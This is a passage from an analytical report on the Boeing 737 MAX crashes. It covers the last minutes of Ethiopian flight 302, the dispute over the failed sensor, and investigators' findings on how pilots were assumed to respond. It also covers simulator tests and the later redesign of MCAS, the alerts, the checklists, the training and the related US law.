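The aircraft accelerated from 267 to 332 knots between the first MCAS activation and the cutout. It passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots at 05:41:21, which set off a clacking overspeed warning that continued for the rest of the flight. Both pilots remarked on the speed, but it kept rising and then settled between 360 and 375 knots.

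Air loads grow with the square of the speed. With the stabilizer and elevators at the same angles, the load on them would have been about 1.5 times as great at the cutout as when MCAS first acted, and about 1.9 times as great at 367 knots. The crew therefore had the best chance of turning the wheel immediately after the cutout, but the first officer did not try until more than a minute later.

The aircraft was still flying at roughly takeoff thrust. EAIB reports that the fan speed setting, which governs thrust, remained at about 94 percent for most of the flight. The automatic throttle would normally have changed to climb thrust, but the false angle had corrupted the left airspeed. When the flight management computer detected that the left and right values did not match, it stopped sending valid commands, and the automatic throttle stayed armed without moving the levers. There was no alert,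 and the only sign was that the display still showed "ARM" instead of changing to "N1".

The pilots could have pulled the thrust levers back by hand. According to AirlineRatings, the BEA's view is that the failure to reduce thrust led to excessive speed and made the aircraft extremely difficult to control manually. The physics supports this, but the captain's instruments gave him reasons not to slow down. His stick shaker was warning of a stall, and the striped band that marks unsafe speeds covered his whole speed display. The computer on his side had calculated a minimum speed above the aircraft's maximum speed, so every speed on the display appeared wrong.

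Reducing thrust would also have made the nose heavier at first, because the 737's engines hang below the wings and their thrust tends to push the nose up. The crew would have had to accept that for some seconds before the lower speed began to help.

### Why the crew seem to have reconnected the motor

At 05:43:04 the captain asked whether they should pull together and said the pitch was not enough. Four seconds later he said, "Put them up." EAIB reports a click that sounded like the cutout switches returning to their normal position. At about 05:43:11, some 32 seconds before the recording ended, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from a thumb switch. It records them only when both cutout switches are in the normal position, so the motor must have been connected again by then.

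The crew's purpose is less certain. The captain may have wanted electric trim because the wheel had not worked and both pilots were struggling to hold the nose up. He asked for the autopilot, which would have needed the motor to trim, two seconds after saying "Put them up", so that may have been his reason instead, or part of it. The recordings do not show who moved the switches, and "them" could refer to something else.

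The autopilot could not have engaged, because it does so only when the force on the column is less than 5 pounds, and the crew had been pulling with about 100. Electric trim was more promising, but the crew used it only briefly. They had about ten seconds between reconnecting the motor and the next MCAS activation, and holding the switch for longer would have delayed MCAS further. At the earlier rate, ten seconds of trimming would have restored about two units, if the motor could still move the stabilizer that fast against the heavier load.

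The FAA's directive of November 2018 had told crews to leave the switches in CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. If the crew remembered this, they were disobeying an instruction that had left them without a usable way to trim. The captain of Lion Air flight 043 had also reconnected the trim motor, but he had time to cut the power again when the nose-down trim returned.

MCAS activated at 05:43:21 and moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0. Near the end of this movement, the average pull on the columns fell from 100 to 78 pounds over 3.5 seconds, and the nose dropped from just above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it. The crew then pulled harder, with up to 110 pounds according to EAIB's summary or 180 according to its detailed history, but the nose kept falling. When the recording stopped, the aircraft was pointing more than 40 degrees down and descending at over 33,000 feet a minute.

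### The dispute over the sensor

EAIB attributed the false angle to electrical problems in the aircraft, while the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the vane and broken it off. International rules give the states taking part in an investigation 60 days to comment on the draft report. The investigating state must then include their comments in the final report or, if those states ask, attach them. According to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*, EAIB neither included nor attached the final versions of the American and French comments. The NTSB (2022) therefore published its comments itself on 27 December, four days after the Ethiopian report came out, and the BEA did the same in January.

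EAIB bases its argument partly on the aircraft's history. In December 2018, less than three weeks after delivery, pilots began to report erratic altitude and vertical speed readings, and on one approach the aircraft rolled with the autopilot on. Days before the crash, the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, developed a fault, and a power socket in the cockpit stopped working. EAIB argues that a bird strike could not explain any of these problems. It also objects that Collins Aerospace, which made the sensor, did not examine faults in the wiring or power supply in its laboratory tests.

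Investigators walked along about 3,000 feet of the runway twice and found no bird remains and no vane. Staff posted beside the runway to scare birds away also reported finding nothing.

The NTSB says it gave the EAIB evidence that the angle of attack vane had separated, and that the final report left this evidence out. According to Flightradar24, the NTSB also called the electrical explanation unsupported. The BEA apparently accepts that the vane broke, since its comments refer to "the rupture of the angle of attack vane".

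EAIB's own technical data favour the NTSB's explanation. The anti-ice light came on at 05:38:48, and it lights three to five seconds after the current to the vane's heater drops, so the heater failed at almost the same moment as the angle-of-attack reading began to go wrong, at 05:38:44. The heater is inside the vane, so losing the vane would account for both. It would also explain why the stick shaker and the airspeed went wrong together, although they use separate measuring devices on the same shaft. A weight inside the sensor balances the vane, and without the vane this weight could swing the shaft to an extreme angle.

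An electrical fault could in principle have done all this, but it would have had to disable the heater and corrupt both devices within about a second, while leaving their signals plausible enough for the computers to accept. The earlier faults are weak evidence of such a fault. Mechanics had dealt with the December problems, which had not returned, and neither the cockpit socket nor the auxiliary power unit has an obvious connection with the vane. When the report came out, Ethiopia's transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, said it confirmed that nothing had been wrong before takeoff, according to the state news agency ENA (2022). This is hard to reconcile with EAIB's emphasis on a history of electrical trouble.

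The runway search doesn't rule out a bird strike either. The angle began to deviate as the aircraft passed over a taxiway at the far end of the area the EAIB says it searched. Any debris would have been moving forward at nearly the aircraft's speed and could have landed well beyond that point.

If the NTSB is right, the Ethiopian sensor worked until the aircraft was in the air, so the crew could not have learned of the fault before departure. The Lion Air sensor had given wrong readings since it was installed, and a proper test or a fuller log entry could have revealed the fault.

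Neither explanation accounts for why the computers accepted an angle of 74.5 degrees, about five times the reading on the other side. According to EAIB, the air data computer checked the sensor's electrical signal and whether the measured angle was within the vane's physical range of movement, but not whether an airliner could plausibly be flying at that angle.

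## Tests of the assumptions about pilots, from 2019

By March 2019, three crews had faced false MCAS activations in airline service, and none had responded as Boeing expected. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States on 13 March, three days after flight 302 crashed, and the grounding became worldwide. Over the following year, investigators, regulators and airline crews tested the assumption behind Boeing's hazard rating that a trained pilot quickly recognises a failure and chooses the right procedure.

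### One fault, several checklists

The NTSB published its argument on 26 September 2019, before Indonesia or Ethiopia had finished investigating, so it worked from their preliminary reports. It asked whether Boeing had good grounds for its prediction about how pilots in general would react, and did not judge the pilots themselves. In its announcement, the NTSB (2019) quoted its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

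According to the NTSB, one bad angle-of-attack reading on each of the three flights set off the stick shaker and the alerts for disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. The flight 302 crew also got a master caution, a general light that directs pilots to look for a more specific one. Pilots had separate checklists for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer, but no working alert identified the false angle as the common cause.

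The NTSB explains that this is a general problem in aircraft whose systems share data. When one part fails, every system connected to it can raise its own warning. The pilots then have to work out the cause from the warnings, or at least decide which action is most urgent.

Some of the warnings also seemed to contradict each other. *Statement of Michael Stumo* (Stumo, 2020) quotes Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed on the Hudson River in 2009. He said that the failed sensor triggered two false warnings at the same time, a shaking control wheel for too little speed and a loud clacking for too much. On flight 302 only the low-speed warning was false, since the aircraft was above its maximum speed.

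American rules already required alerts to help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do, and to be understandable even when several appear at once. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly to a failure, but the NTSB points out that this depended partly on the manufacturer showing that its controls and warnings were designed to minimise crew errors. Boeing could hardly have shown this for a false MCAS activation, since neither its safety assessment nor its simulator tests had covered the alerts that would come with one.

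This argument fits flight 610 best, because the first officer spent more than five minutes on an airspeed checklist while MCAS kept activating. The pilots of flight 302 used the cutout switches without starting a wrong checklist, and they had difficulty because they used them before trimming the aircraft. The captain of flight 043 worked out what to do despite the same warnings. Nobody had flown the same fault without the alerts, so the flights cannot show how much the alerts delayed the pilots.

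The NTSB saw a similar pattern in the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pitot probes, the tubes that sense airspeed, had become blocked. The BEA concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blockage from the successive failure messages or connect the messages with the right procedure.

The A330, unlike the 737, had a central screen for displaying faults. A modern alerting system might have helped the MAX crews, but flight 447 suggests that the benefit of such systems may be limited. A screen that lists every consequence of a failure can still leave the pilots to work out the cause. The BEA had recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning for such cases. The NTSB recorded EASA's response as only "partially adequate", and the recommendation was closed by 2 February 2019, five weeks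 before flight 302.

### The seven recommendations

The NTSB addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA. In substance, it asked the agency to:

1. Make Boeing recheck every MAX safety assessment that had assumed immediate, correct pilot action against unwanted flight control movements. Boeing should consider all the alerts that could accompany the failure and change the design, procedures or training where needed.
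2. Require the same of the manufacturers of all other airliners certified in the United States.
3. Inform foreign regulators of the second recommendation and encourage them to consider it for the aircraft they certify.
4. Develop robust methods, with industry and human-factors experts, for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into its regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that the guidance allows.
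6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly which failure to deal with first.
7. Require such tools on airliners.

The NTSB also considered aircraft other than the MAX because the FAA was still using the same process to certify them. It thought that better ways of testing pilots' responses had probably become available since 1988, when the FAA issued its main guidance on safety assessments, but that manufacturers did not use them routinely and the FAA did not require them to.

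The NTSB cannot impose its recommendations, because it investigates accidents and does not regulate. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, Sumwalt (2019) told a Senate committee that KNKT had repeated all seven recommendations in its final report on flight 610.

### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing had allowed pilots about four seconds to respond to unwanted trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces this figure to FAA guidance for test flights. The FAA had set up the review panel under Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities.

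Test pilots know when a failure is coming and could correct it at once, so the guidance tells them to wait, to allow for an ordinary pilot's delay. It often assumes one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. The panel found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this instruction for test pilots into an assumption about airline pilots. Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome the movement of about 1.1 degrees that MCAS could cause in four seconds.

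The panel found no studies to support either the one-second or the three-second figure. The three-second figure goes back decades, and the panel cites autopilot guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Pilots now have more reliable automation and may not monitor it as closely. The guidance also required manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so a manufacturer that used the standard figure did not have to show that it suited the particular failure.

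The evidence the panel did find pointed to longer times. In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines, took many seconds and sometimes many minutes to recognise and respond to malfunctions. These pilots usually have less training than airline crews. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), by Casner, Geven and Williams, is more relevant because it tested qualified, active airline pilots. According to the panel, the airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

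The same three seconds also limited how much mistrim Boeing had to test. One certification rule requires an aircraft to remain controllable when it is out of trim by as much as three seconds of trimming would produce. Boeing used the normal electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees a second, which gave 0.6 degrees. MCAS's rate would have given 0.81 degrees. One full MCAS activation could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees, about four times what Boeing had tested under this rule.

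Assuming a more realistic reaction time would not have accounted for the danger of repeated activations. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one because the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each, which none of the three crews did consistently.

### A worst case that hid a likelier one

The panel also explains how Boeing's safety analysis missed the failure that caused both crashes. Boeing used a method called single and multiple failure analysis to trace how a fault spreads through the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it analysed only what it considered the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS.

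This left out the case of one false sensor and one good one. Two failures at once are much less likely than one, so a catastrophic result may be tolerable if the combination is rare enough. MCAS made a single failure far more dangerous, but an analysis of double failures alone could not show this. The panel concluded that MCAS had invalidated earlier assumptions about how crews would respond to a false angle. Boeing had carried those assumptions over from previous aircraft without formally checking them, and had not fully assessed the crew's workload.

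Whether Boeing rechecked MCAS after making it stronger is disputed. The last documented safety analysis the panel could find used a version of the software requirements with only the high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in the next version and considered a new analysis unnecessary because it regarded high speed as the critical case.

No one designed human-factors tests for MCAS. Boeing had not identified it as subject to the rule on equipment for use by the flight crew, perhaps because pilots were not supposed to operate it. But they were supposed to stop it if it failed, which a crew can also do well or badly.

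Under Boeing's own instructions for safe design, designers should remove a hazard, or protect against it in the design, before relying on pilots. The panel found that Boeing had not followed this order with MCAS. Some of its members recommended that the FAA re-examine every hazard rated "major" whose main protection was crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic. They also wanted manufacturers to test cases in which pilots do not behave as assumed, such as when they fail to trim out a fault completely. These recommendations were the views of individual members, since the FAA had not asked the panel to agree on them.

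The NTSB proposed better diagnostic tools, which would make it easier for pilots to diagnose a failure but would still require them to do so. The panel preferred to reduce the number of failures in which the aircraft's survival depends on a quick diagnosis.

### What earlier accidents and studies had shown

Researchers had described the problem of multiple alerts long before the MAX. In 1996, an FAA human-factors team warned that the number and variety of secondary warnings could make it hard for a crew to find the main failure. The team said pilots needed better tools to diagnose system failures.

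The NTSB also relied on *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2005), a NASA report by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes. In the NTSB's summary, emergencies take extra effort because they are stressful and pilots rarely get to practise for them. Several alerts at once may overload the crew. Their attention may then narrow, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. Under these conditions, a pilot could see and hear everything and still not connect the stabilizer's movement with a checklist learned for a different situation.

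*Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents* (Mumaw, 2017) reviewed 46 airline accidents between 1998 and 2014. In the vast majority, the crew either received no alert about the hazard or received one that did not help them enough. Mumaw also looked at how alerting systems had developed and found "naïve assumptions about pilot reliability in monitoring". A related NASA report, *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents*, cites a 2014 analysis by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which also found that alerts had not produced the right response from pilots who had lost track of their aircraft's speed or attitude.

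Mumaw's figures show that when an alert fails to prevent an accident, the reason is often something other than the crew not noticing it. They do not show how often alerts fail, or imply that most are useless, because studies of accidents leave out flights on which an alert worked and the crew landed safely.

The FAA also had evidence that pilots may not follow a new instruction even when the warning is simple. Helios Airways flight 522 crashed in 2005, and the next year the FAA ordered 737 crews to put on their oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude horn sounded. The horn warns that the cabin's air pressure is too low. Later, an FAA inspector was aboard a major American airline's 737 when the horn sounded, and the crew did not put on their masks. After more reports of crews failing to recognise the horn, the FAA ordered a briefing on it before the first flight of the day and after any change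 of crew.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review used this example to argue that changes in procedure can be ineffective and that regulators should consider regular briefings when a procedure serves as temporary protection after a fatal crash. The FAA did not order such briefings in its directive after the Lion Air crash. The incident is a reason to doubt the FAA's assumption that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to a far more confusing fault, although a single flight cannot establish a failure rate.

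### Noticing, diagnosing, choosing and acting

A single reaction time covers several tasks that can go wrong separately. Mumaw sorted alerting failures into detection, understanding, action selection, prioritization and execution. If prioritization is counted as part of action selection, a pilot can be delayed in noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing it, choosing a response or carrying it out. The table applies these four categories to the three flights.

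| Flight | Noticing | Diagnosing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 043 | Third pilot warned of a dive; first officer reported a heavy column | Captain recognised a runaway after 3 min 40 s | Cutout switches | Cutout worked; crew trimmed by hand |
| 610 | Captain pulled back within 2 s | Neither pilot identified the runaway | Airspeed Unreliable checklist | Captain mostly trimmed well; first officer trimmed too little |
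| 302 | Captain pulled with about 90 lb during the first activation | Recordings do not show what the pilots thought the cause was | First officer proposed the cutout after about 35 s | Crew cut the power before trimming fully and could not trim by hand |

The flight 610 crew never worked out what was wrong. The flight 302 crew chose the cutout fairly quickly and had the most trouble carrying out the response. Noticing the nose drop was not the main problem on any of these flights.

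These delays need different remedies. A louder warning may help a pilot notice a problem, but it could make diagnosis harder in an already noisy cockpit. A message naming the failed sensor could help with diagnosis. The crew would learn from it to trim before using the cutout switches only if it was linked to the right checklist, and no checklist would make the trim wheel easier to turn.

### Simulator sessions during the grounding

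In March 2019, pilots recreated the Lion Air fault in a simulator. The New York Times' *In Test of Boeing Jet, Pilots Had 40 Seconds to Fix Error* (2019) cites two people involved in the tests, who said the pilots had less than 40 seconds to override MCAS after the sensor failure triggered it. If they took longer, they could not recover from the dive.

The captain of flight 610 controlled the aircraft for much longer than 40 seconds by repeatedly trimming against MCAS, so that limit cannot have applied to every crew. It presumably applied to pilots who left most of the unwanted trim uncorrected. Even for them, using the cutout switches within 40 seconds was not always enough, since the flight 302 crew used them after 38 seconds but could not restore the trim afterwards.

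The FAA held another set of sessions in June to test a fault in the flight control computer. *Newly stringent FAA tests spur a fundamental software redesign*, a press report, describes 33 scenarios in which testers changed five bits, the ones and zeros in which a computer stores data. Cosmic rays can occasionally cause such changes. The testers treated the five changes as a single fault. They chose them in light of the two crashes to produce the worst combinations of failures.

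News outlets soon reported that test pilots had struggled with one of these failures. Engadget's *FAA discovers another potential risk with the Boeing 737 Max* (2019) cites a CNN source who said the pilots had found it difficult to recover "in a matter of seconds". Other reports suggest that the delay came from the aircraft's response rather than from the pilots being slow to recognise the runaway. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the test pilot began the runaway stabilizer checklist but found that the electric trim switches did not respond while the stabilizer kept moving nose-down. The faulty processor had become overwhelmed with data. *FAA pilots find new flaw with Boeing 737 Max* (Youn, Kerley and colleagues, 2019) also cites sources who said the way the computer processed data made the recovery procedure harder to follow quickly.

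If these anonymous accounts are right, the pilot noticed the problem and chose the right checklist but was delayed in carrying it out, because the fault that moved the stabilizer also slowed one of the controls for stopping it. Better training in recognising a runaway would not have prevented the delay. The Air Current reports that the pilot eventually recovered, but the FAA still classed the failure as catastrophic. The FAA did not assume that an airline crew would do as well as the test pilot.

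The pilots in the December 2019 sessions were much more like those who would fly the MAX. Crews from American Airlines, United Airlines, Southwest Airlines and Aeromexico took a revised training course that Boeing had proposed, then flew several emergencies in a simulator with Boeing's revised MCAS software. Claims Journal (2020) carried a Bloomberg report on the results, based on a letter the FAA sent to Boeing on 19 February 2020.

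None of the crews lost their aircraft, but the FAA described extensive errors. Pilots did not finish emergency checklists related to MCAS. They also had difficulty with the procedures for failed sensors, false airspeed and altitude readings, and the autopilot. The autopilot's behavior confused some of them, and dealing with the aircraft's warnings distracted them.

According to another press account, which a pilot quoted in the online forum thread *Boeing recommends 737 Max Sim for all* (2020), many of the pilots relied on their flying skills instead of the correct procedures. This source is second-hand, but it fits the FAA's account of unfinished checklists and no crashes. The captain of flight 610 similarly kept control for several minutes without the runaway stabilizer procedure.

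It is unclear from these reports which cause of delay was most common. A crew may leave a checklist unfinished because they have misdiagnosed the problem, another warning interrupts them, or the aircraft seems to be under control again. To separate these causes, the FAA would have needed to publish when each crew noticed the failure, what they thought it was and which steps they missed.

On 7 January 2020, after months of resistance, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. It cited the test results and changes to the aircraft, according to AINonline's *Boeing Recommends Sim Training Requirement for Max* (2020). The FAA told Boeing in its February letter that more tests were necessary, and asked experts from Europe, Canada and Brazil to carry out similar reviews. Regulators later made training in a full flight simulator compulsory (FAA, *N 8900.569*, 2020). The FAA's summary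 of the return-to-service work (2022) lists "Flightcrew Recognition and Response" as a safety issue separate from the single sensor and the repeated activations.

### How far simulator results apply to airline flights

Pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong. Their regular checks follow standard scenarios, so they often know which failure is coming and can prepare for it. An airline crew on an ordinary departure has no such warning, and surprise can delay each step of their response. As with the Lion Air investigators' sessions of December 2018, pilots' difficulties in a simulator are therefore better evidence of how crews would cope in flight than their successes are.

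The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA pilots who evaluated training were representative of airline pilots. When the FAA checked a training course in flight, an experienced airline captain sat in the left seat and an experienced test pilot in the right. The first officer of flight 302 had 361 flying hours. American airline pilots usually need at least 1,500, but other countries allow far fewer.

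The December sessions partly corrected this problem by using airline crews. But the crews all came from four North American airlines, and the FAA's letter, as reported, does not give the number of crews or the share that made each error. The sessions therefore cannot provide a failure rate for MAX pilots worldwide. They are also weak evidence of how the same crews would have managed the original MCAS, because the crews flew with the revised software.

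The June test has the opposite limitation, because the testers had picked an unusually severe computer fault and the result doesn't show how often pilots would meet it. A rare, deliberately difficult fault is still a reasonable choice for finding out whether the controls would work when a pilot needed them.

A simulator can also leave out the physical effort a task requires. The Joint Authorities Technical Review used Boeing's engineering simulator, whose manual trim wheel did not reproduce the forces in the real aircraft. Pilots practising the runaway stabilizer procedure there could find it easy to turn the wheel by hand, the final step, although the flight 302 crew had been unable to do so.

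## Changes to the aircraft, its alerts and the rules, 2019–2026

Tests and reviews in 2019 undermined the assumption that pilots would respond promptly and correctly to unwanted trim. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in the United States on 18 November 2020, it required a design that no longer relied on this assumption. According to the FAA's summary of its review, safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The agency had delegated much of the original work to Boeing, but it handled every approval related to the MCAS changes itself.

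Boeing could meet this condition in two ways, and the redesign does some of each. It could make dangerous failures rarer, so that pilots would seldom need to override the stabilizer, or it could leave pilots enough control for a late or imperfect override to work.

### The revised MCAS

Each flight control computer now receives readings from both angle-of-attack vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time after the flaps have retracted, the software switches off MCAS and the Speed Trim System for the rest of the flight. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on the two Lion Air flights and by almost 60 on flight 302, so this check would have disabled MCAS on all three flights. Boeing could not make the limit much tighter, because readings from two working vanes on opposite sides of the fuselage never match exactly.

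When the readings are close enough, the computer uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and the value it used last time. If the vanes read 4 and 7 degrees and the last value was 5, it uses 5. This reduces the effect of small fluctuations in a vane's signal.

Comparing the vanes reduces how often pilots need to override MCAS, but it does not make the override easier. The comparison also stops if the computers detect that a sensor has failed, as they did with the Lion Air aircraft's original sensor. They then discard its signal and MCAS continues with the other vane alone, so a false reading from that vane on the same flight could activate MCAS. The FAA considers such a second failure extremely improbable, and MCAS could move the stabilizer by no more than 2.5 degrees in response.

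MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and it resets only when the angle has dropped well below that threshold. Using the trim switches interrupts MCAS but no longer resets it. When the pilot releases them, MCAS may resume, but only to complete the original command. With the new logic, the false reading that caused 21 activations while the captain of flight 610 was flying could have caused at most one.

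The revised MCAS might not have activated on either accident flight, even without the comparison between vanes. It now activates only if the measured angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. On both flights, the false reading was already high by the time the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

The new reset logic makes the electric trim switches a much better override. A pilot who trims out an activation no longer has to watch for the next one or warn a colleague about it when handing over control.

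Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total. The software compares the stabilizer's current position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS and the Speed Trim System switch off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the limit so that pilots could still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. The FAA does not expect this protection to be needed, given the other changes.

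Pulling back on the column still doesn't interrupt an MCAS command, because the new software exempts MCAS from the column cutout, but pilots should now be able to overcome the command's effect with the column. If this is ever needed, it will matter most to a crew that has not worked out what is wrong and simply pulls back.

### Other faults in sensors, computers and wiring

The FAA's simulator tests of June 2019 showed that a fault inside one flight control computer could also drive the stabilizer nose-down. Boeing responded by making the two computers check each other. Each calculates what the trim command should be and compares this with the commands both are sending. If a computer's commands differ from the calculation for a total of one second, the other computer blocks them and takes over the Speed Trim System. If the faulty computer was running the autopilot, the autopilot disconnects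 with its usual warning.

At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer would move about a quarter of a degree before the computers stopped it, compared with about 1.1 degrees in the four seconds Boeing had originally allowed pilots. In this case the cross-check stops the stabilizer without any action from the pilots, so they need to use an override less often.

Because the new safeguard works only when both flight control computers are working, the FAA changed the list of equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft departs. Airlines could previously fly a MAX with one computer inoperative, or with one of the pilots' electric trim switches broken. The FAA now allows neither. The trim switch rule is a modest change, but it protects an override control that Boeing had relied on in its original safety case.

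Boeing also had to reroute wiring in 12 areas of the aircraft, because a short circuit between certain wires could have run the stabilizer motor. To guard against another faulty sensor like Lion Air's, Collins Aerospace added an independent final check to its repair instructions. Before each aircraft returned to service, airlines had to test both of its sensors with the special fixture that Denpasar's engineers had lacked.

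### Alerts, checklists and training

The AOA DISAGREE alert now works on every MAX, whether or not the airline has bought the angle-of-attack indicator. It comes on when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The display could previously drop the message below 400 feet, and Boeing changed this so that busy pilots would not miss the alert.

MCAS now switches itself off when the vanes disagree, so the crew has no unwanted trim to stop. The alert only gives information, which can help pilots find the cause of the other warnings. A separate light, SPEED TRIM FAIL, shows that MCAS and the Speed Trim System are off, and requires no action from the crew.

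Boeing revised or added eight procedures in the flight manual:

| Procedure | Main change |
|---|---|
| Runaway Stabilizer | Covers trim that is unsuited to the flight conditions, as well as continuous trim; adds speed control to the memory items; notes that slowing down makes the trim wheel easier to turn |
| Stabilizer Trim Inoperative | Gives more emphasis to manual trim, with the same note about speed |
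| Airspeed Unreliable | Lets pilots find a reliable airspeed without looking up reference tables |
| AOA DISAGREE | Sends the crew to Airspeed Unreliable |
| IAS DISAGREE | Also sends the crew there; text unchanged, but now in the flight manual |
| ALT DISAGREE | Sends the crew there if IAS DISAGREE is showing too |
| SPEED TRIM FAIL | States that the Speed Trim System will not work for the rest of the flight |
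| STAB OUT OF TRIM | Tells the crew not to take off if the light is on |

Several of these changes address specific problems on the accident flights. Crews using the revised Airspeed Unreliable checklist may not need to do the weight calculation that occupied the first officer of flight 610. Another revised step explains how to avoid transmitting a false altitude to controllers. When the flight 610 crew asked controllers for their altitude, they were given the false one their own aircraft had transmitted.

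The Runaway Stabilizer checklist now covers trim that occurs "in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions", so pilots can apply it to movement that stops and starts. Its memory items include controlling speed with the thrust levers and using electric trim to reduce the force on the column. These steps address the two main difficulties on flight 302, but crews must still remember them under pressure.

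The trim wheel is unchanged. The FAA required Boeing to calculate and test the force needed to turn it, compared the results with the strength of suitable pilots on a mock-up, and concluded that the wheel met the requirements up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed. Flight 302 was flying 20 to 35 knots faster than that when its first officer tried to trim by hand, so these tests do not show that he could have succeeded. Keeping the speed down is therefore essential to the revised procedure.

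In 2019, FAA evaluators tried an early version of the MAX's new software and decided that pilots would need only ground training. After further software changes, the FAA and the regulators of Europe, Canada and Brazil evaluated the training again, finishing at London Gatwick in September 2020. They decided that every MAX pilot should also train in a full flight simulator. The exercises include an MCAS activation near a stall, a false high angle-of-attack reading on takeoff, and a runaway stabilizer that the crew has to correct by hand. Pilots also practise turning the trim wheel together.

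This training makes override easier because pilots learn how heavy the controls can become and how to respond. Its effect may fade, however. The expert panel that reviewed the redesign for the FAA described the simulator session as a one-time requirement that did not affect pilots' recurrent training.

The FAA judged crews' workload partly from simulator tests with four airline crews, three American and one foreign. Each crew faced at least four of seven faults. In one, an angle-of-attack vane broke off just after the aircraft began to lift its nose, much as the NTSB thinks happened on flight 302. Boeing had not simulated such a failure when it first assessed the hazard from MCAS. Four crews are too few to reliably reveal an uncommon error. If each crew had a 5 percent chance of making one, the chance that none of the four would do so is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. The way the software works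 is therefore stronger evidence for the redesign than these crews' performance.

### Silencing a false stick shaker

After the redesign, a faulty angle-of-attack vane could still set off the stick shaker, which had shaken the controls of Lion Air flight 043 for about 96 minutes. Foreign regulators suggested letting pilots pull its circuit breaker. This would override a warning rather than a control, and could free some of the crew's attention for other tasks.

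The FAA agreed that pilots should ideally have a way to silence false alarms, but after simulator trials it decided against having them pull a circuit breaker to stop the stick shaker. Six FAA pilots flew 42 test cases. All of them eventually pulled the right breaker, but they could not do so while properly strapped in or without taking too much attention away from flying. One had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the shaker but caused other faults that the crew had trouble assessing.

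The FAA also had to decide whether the noise was dangerous enough to require a remedy. It rated a false stick shaker "major", based on its simulator tests and similar events on the NG. Boeing had given a false MCAS activation the same rating, and both ratings depend on how well pilots can handle the failure. The comparison is limited, however, because a false stick shaker does not move the aircraft's controls, and several crews had landed safely with one.

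When EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, it, unlike the FAA, allowed crews to stop a falsely activated stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, so that the noise would not distract them. Both regulators considered the noise a burden, but they disagreed about whether pulling a breaker was worse. The FAA's tests are good evidence that the breaker was badly placed for this purpose, but much weaker evidence that pilots should put up with the noise, because Boeing could remove the objection to stopping it by supplying a proper switch.

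A pilot who silences a stall warning also has to be sure that it is false. With two angle-of-attack vanes, the aircraft can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which reading is wrong. EASA asked Boeing to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data to help resolve such disagreements. If the vanes read 5 and 26 degrees and an independent estimate is 6, the vane reading 26 is probably at fault. Boeing's answer was a synthetic system, which estimates the angle from other data instead of using a third vane. According to the trade blog Gate Checked, the system helps to detect a faulty physical sensor.

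### The crew-alerting law and its exemption

In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One provision required new airliner designs to have a crew-alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisory messages and helps pilots decide which problem to deal with first. The 737's separate lights and messages did not meet this standard. The FAA could still certify designs without such a system until late December 2022.

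The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already certified, but the smaller MAX 7 and larger MAX 10 were not and were going to miss the deadline. They would have needed major alterations to comply, according to AVweb's *MAX 10 Gets Certification Flight Test Nod*. In December 2022, Congress limited the requirement to designs whose makers had applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, which let both models keep the older system.

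Congress attached conditions to this exemption, and they cover the whole MAX family. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes two required additions, a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or an equivalent of either. One year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, it may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX whose design lacks these additions. Three years after that certification, no MAX may operate without them.

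The exemption's conditions go further than the original law in one respect, because they require airlines to modify aircraft already flying, while the law would have left the MAX 8 and MAX 9 as they were. But they replace a general duty to help pilots set priorities with protection against one kind of sensor failure and the false warnings that come with it.

### Should the 737 keep its older alerts?

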